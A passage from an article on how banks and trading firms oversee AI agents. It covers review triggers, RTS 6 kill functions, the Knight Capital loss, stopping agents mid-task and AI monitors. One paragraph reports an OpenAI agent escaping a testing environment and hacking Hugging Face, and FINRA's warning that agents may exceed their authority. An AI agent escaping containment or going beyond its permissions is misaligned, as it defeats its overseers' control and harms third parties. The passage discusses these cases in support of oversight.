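To find out what the triggers miss, the lender has to review some unflagged decisions. Reviewing 100 of these a day would take another ten hours. Over 20 working days, the sample would contain about eight errors, of which reviewers would recognise perhaps six. That is too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but enough to show that some unflagged decisions are wrong. Without such a sample, the lender might see 42 corrected errors a day and conclude that its oversight was working well.

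The averages also hide days when reviewers have far more cases. If an update to the language model made the triggers fire on 9% of decisions, the same four people would have 900 cases and two minutes for each. The lender needs a rule for this in advance, such as letting cases queue, bringing in more reviewers or slowing the agent down. Without one, the reviewers will probably just work faster.

### Lessons from algorithmic trading

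Trading firms have faced a similar problem for years because their algorithms send orders faster than people can approve them. The EU's main rules for controlling these algorithms are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6. Unlike the Financial Stability Board's practices, RTS 6 is binding, and it applies to investment firms whether or not their algorithms use AI.

RTS 6 combines all four kinds of continuous oversight. While a firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of an algorithm and independent risk staff must monitor its activity in real time. Alerts about unexpected activity must reach them within five seconds. After an algorithm repeats a strategy a preset number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must also assess and validate its systems every year.

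Other controls block orders whose price, value or volume exceeds set limits. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders if these controls fail.

The loss at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows why alerts and kill functions need people who know how to use them. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician failed to install new software on one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, new orders activated obsolete code on that server. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders into the market. It lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading.

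Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During the crisis, employees removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old code there too and worsened the problem.

Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, it would have lost about $60 million during a six-minute review if the orders had continued. When losses mount this quickly, automatic limits have to take effect before a person intervenes.

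Under the European Securities and Markets Authority's February 2026 briefing, a firm that bought its algorithm could not excuse a missed alert by blaming the vendor. The briefing is guidance, but it is based on monitoring duties that are legally binding.

The precedent is less helpful for lending. Software can catch a bad order by comparing its price and quantity with a limit, but the fictional refusal had nothing so obviously wrong with it. A trading firm also sees its losses quickly, but a bank may never learn that it refused a good borrower.

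RTS 6 requires human monitoring during the hours when a firm sends orders, and lenders could apply a similar rule. For example, a bank whose staff go home at six could let its lending agent read applications overnight but hold all refusals until morning.

### Stopping an agent halfway

A trading firm that cancels its unexecuted orders still owns whatever it has already bought. Stopping an agent that does other work also leaves its completed steps in place, and there are often more of them to sort out.

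Suppose an agent pays a supplier by checking the invoice, sending the payment instruction and then marking the invoice as paid. If someone stops the agent between the last two steps, the money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, so the agent may pay again when it restarts. The kill switch can prevent further payments but cannot retrieve one already sent, because in the EU an instant credit transfer must reach the recipient within ten seconds, and a payer generally cannot revoke a payment order after their bank receives it.

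A common safeguard is to give each payment a unique reference that the payment system accepts only once. Before restarting the agent, staff should also compare its records with the bank's.

Stopping a lending agent can hurt customers. If it has approved a mortgage but not released the money, the borrower could lose the house. If it has decided to refuse an application but not sent the letter, the applicant keeps waiting, and a US lender's 30-day deadline for notifying them still applies. If it has wrongly recorded a missed payment, the error will remain after a restart unless someone deletes it.

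A firm therefore needs to decide, for each stage of the work, whether the agent should finish, undo what it has done or hand the case to a person. The June draft described a kill switch as including gradual restriction as well as complete shutdown. For example, a lending agent might stop accepting new applications, pass undecided applications to staff and complete only the payments a person had already approved.

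*Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from the Dubai financial regulator (DFSA) that does not set policy, treats unfinished work as part of recovery. It covers the need to complete that work, reconcile the outcomes and test recovery arrangements. A test should include interrupting the agent partway through a task, such as just after a payment leaves, because a bank that tests its kill switch only on an idle agent learns very little about stopping a busy one.

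The stop mechanism must also work if the agent does not follow an instruction to stop. The Express Tribune mentions a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A firm should therefore be able to revoke an agent's credentials and block its access to payment systems. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends access controls that can change or withdraw permissions in real time.

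### Fixed rules or principles

The Financial Stability Board leaves such details to firms, and its June draft expressly avoided a prescriptive approach. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, welcomed the consultation (GFMA, 2026).

There are good reasons to give firms this freedom. A €10,000 approval limit might suit an agent that pays household bills but would stop a corporate treasury agent at almost every payment. Supervisors also revise rules slowly, while vendors may replace the model inside an agent several times a year. A firm that must follow an outdated rule may spend reviewers' time on cases that no longer carry much risk.

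But principles leave each firm to judge its own controls. A bank could describe its triggers as risk-based even if they flagged only 5% of wrong decisions, and nobody outside the bank would know. RTS 6 shows that fixed requirements can work when they apply to the control instead of the business decision, since it sets a five-second limit on alerts without dictating what firms trade.

Supervisors could take a similar approach to agents by requiring firms to write down their triggers, test them with planted errors and sample the decisions that pass without review. Firms would still choose the thresholds. No authority appears to have adopted exactly this combination, though the board asks for clear triggers in its final text, which is a step towards the first requirement.

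The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies mainly on existing rules. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), first published in October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. These examples are guidance, not new rules for agents. According to a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), they are meant to help firms apply the existing framework to AI.

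The FCA followed this on 24 November with a page specifically on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This wider audience makes sense because a customer's payment agent may come from a technology company instead of a bank. It also creates an enforcement problem, since much of the FCA's rulebook applies only to the firms it authorises.

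In its December 2025 annual oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers in the US, warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and follow chains of steps that are hard to audit. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to monitor an agent's access to systems, and how to track its actions.

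The FINRA report creates no new duties. Brokers must already have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities rules, whatever technology they use. FINRA and the FCA thus take broadly similar positions. Firms have to fit agents into existing rules, and no legal formula sets how many decisions a person must approve.

### AI systems that monitor agents

Even 30 hours of review a day would cover only final decisions. The Asian Banker notes in its account of the June draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. The Financial Stability Board doubted that people could monitor all this in real time as firms used more agents. It favoured a human-in-command approach, in which people set boundaries for agents instead of approving each decision, and expected some monitoring to need AI.

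This is a realistic response to the volume, but people would still have to investigate the monitor's false alarms. If each of the lender's 10,000 daily decisions took 200 steps, a monitor that wrongly flagged one step in 1,000 would raise 2,000 false alarms a day. Investigating them at six minutes each would take 200 hours, far more than the 30 hours of review that the triggers require. The monitor would need to combine related warnings and send people only warnings about steps that could change an outcome or cause harm.

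The lender also has to check that the monitor works, for example by planting errors that the agent's developers did not anticipate. A monitor that uses the same language model as the agent may make the same mistakes, so the lender should keep simpler checks, such as the rule that detects reversals.

People's ability to step in may decline as AI takes over routine work. 葉 reports that the board's final text warns about deskilling, the loss of professional skills through reliance on AI. A loan officer who sees only the 3% of cases that triggers flag may forget what an ordinary application looks like and would then struggle if the bank had to switch the agent off. A lender could reduce this risk by having officers decide some routine applications from scratch, which would also give it human decisions to compare with the agent's.

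The board states that even when machines do most of the monitoring, "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability". The AI Act likewise places its duties on providers and deployers, and a bank cannot transfer them to a monitoring system. A contract may let the bank recover money from a vendor whose monitoring product failed, but the bank still has to deal with the refused applicant and the supervisor.

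The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime partly settles which individual answers for a failure by making named executives responsible for particular areas of a firm. A regulator can take action against a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A head of lending, for example, could not avoid responsibility merely because an AI monitor had raised no alert, though relying on a well-tested monitor might count as a reasonable step.

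Below that level, the June draft recommends recording who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. For the fictional agent, the record would need to show who set the triggers, who approved the monitor, who can stop the agent and who responds to alerts at night. Each of them needs the authority and information to do the job. For example, the person on call should be able to suspend the agent after an alert without waiting until morning for permission.
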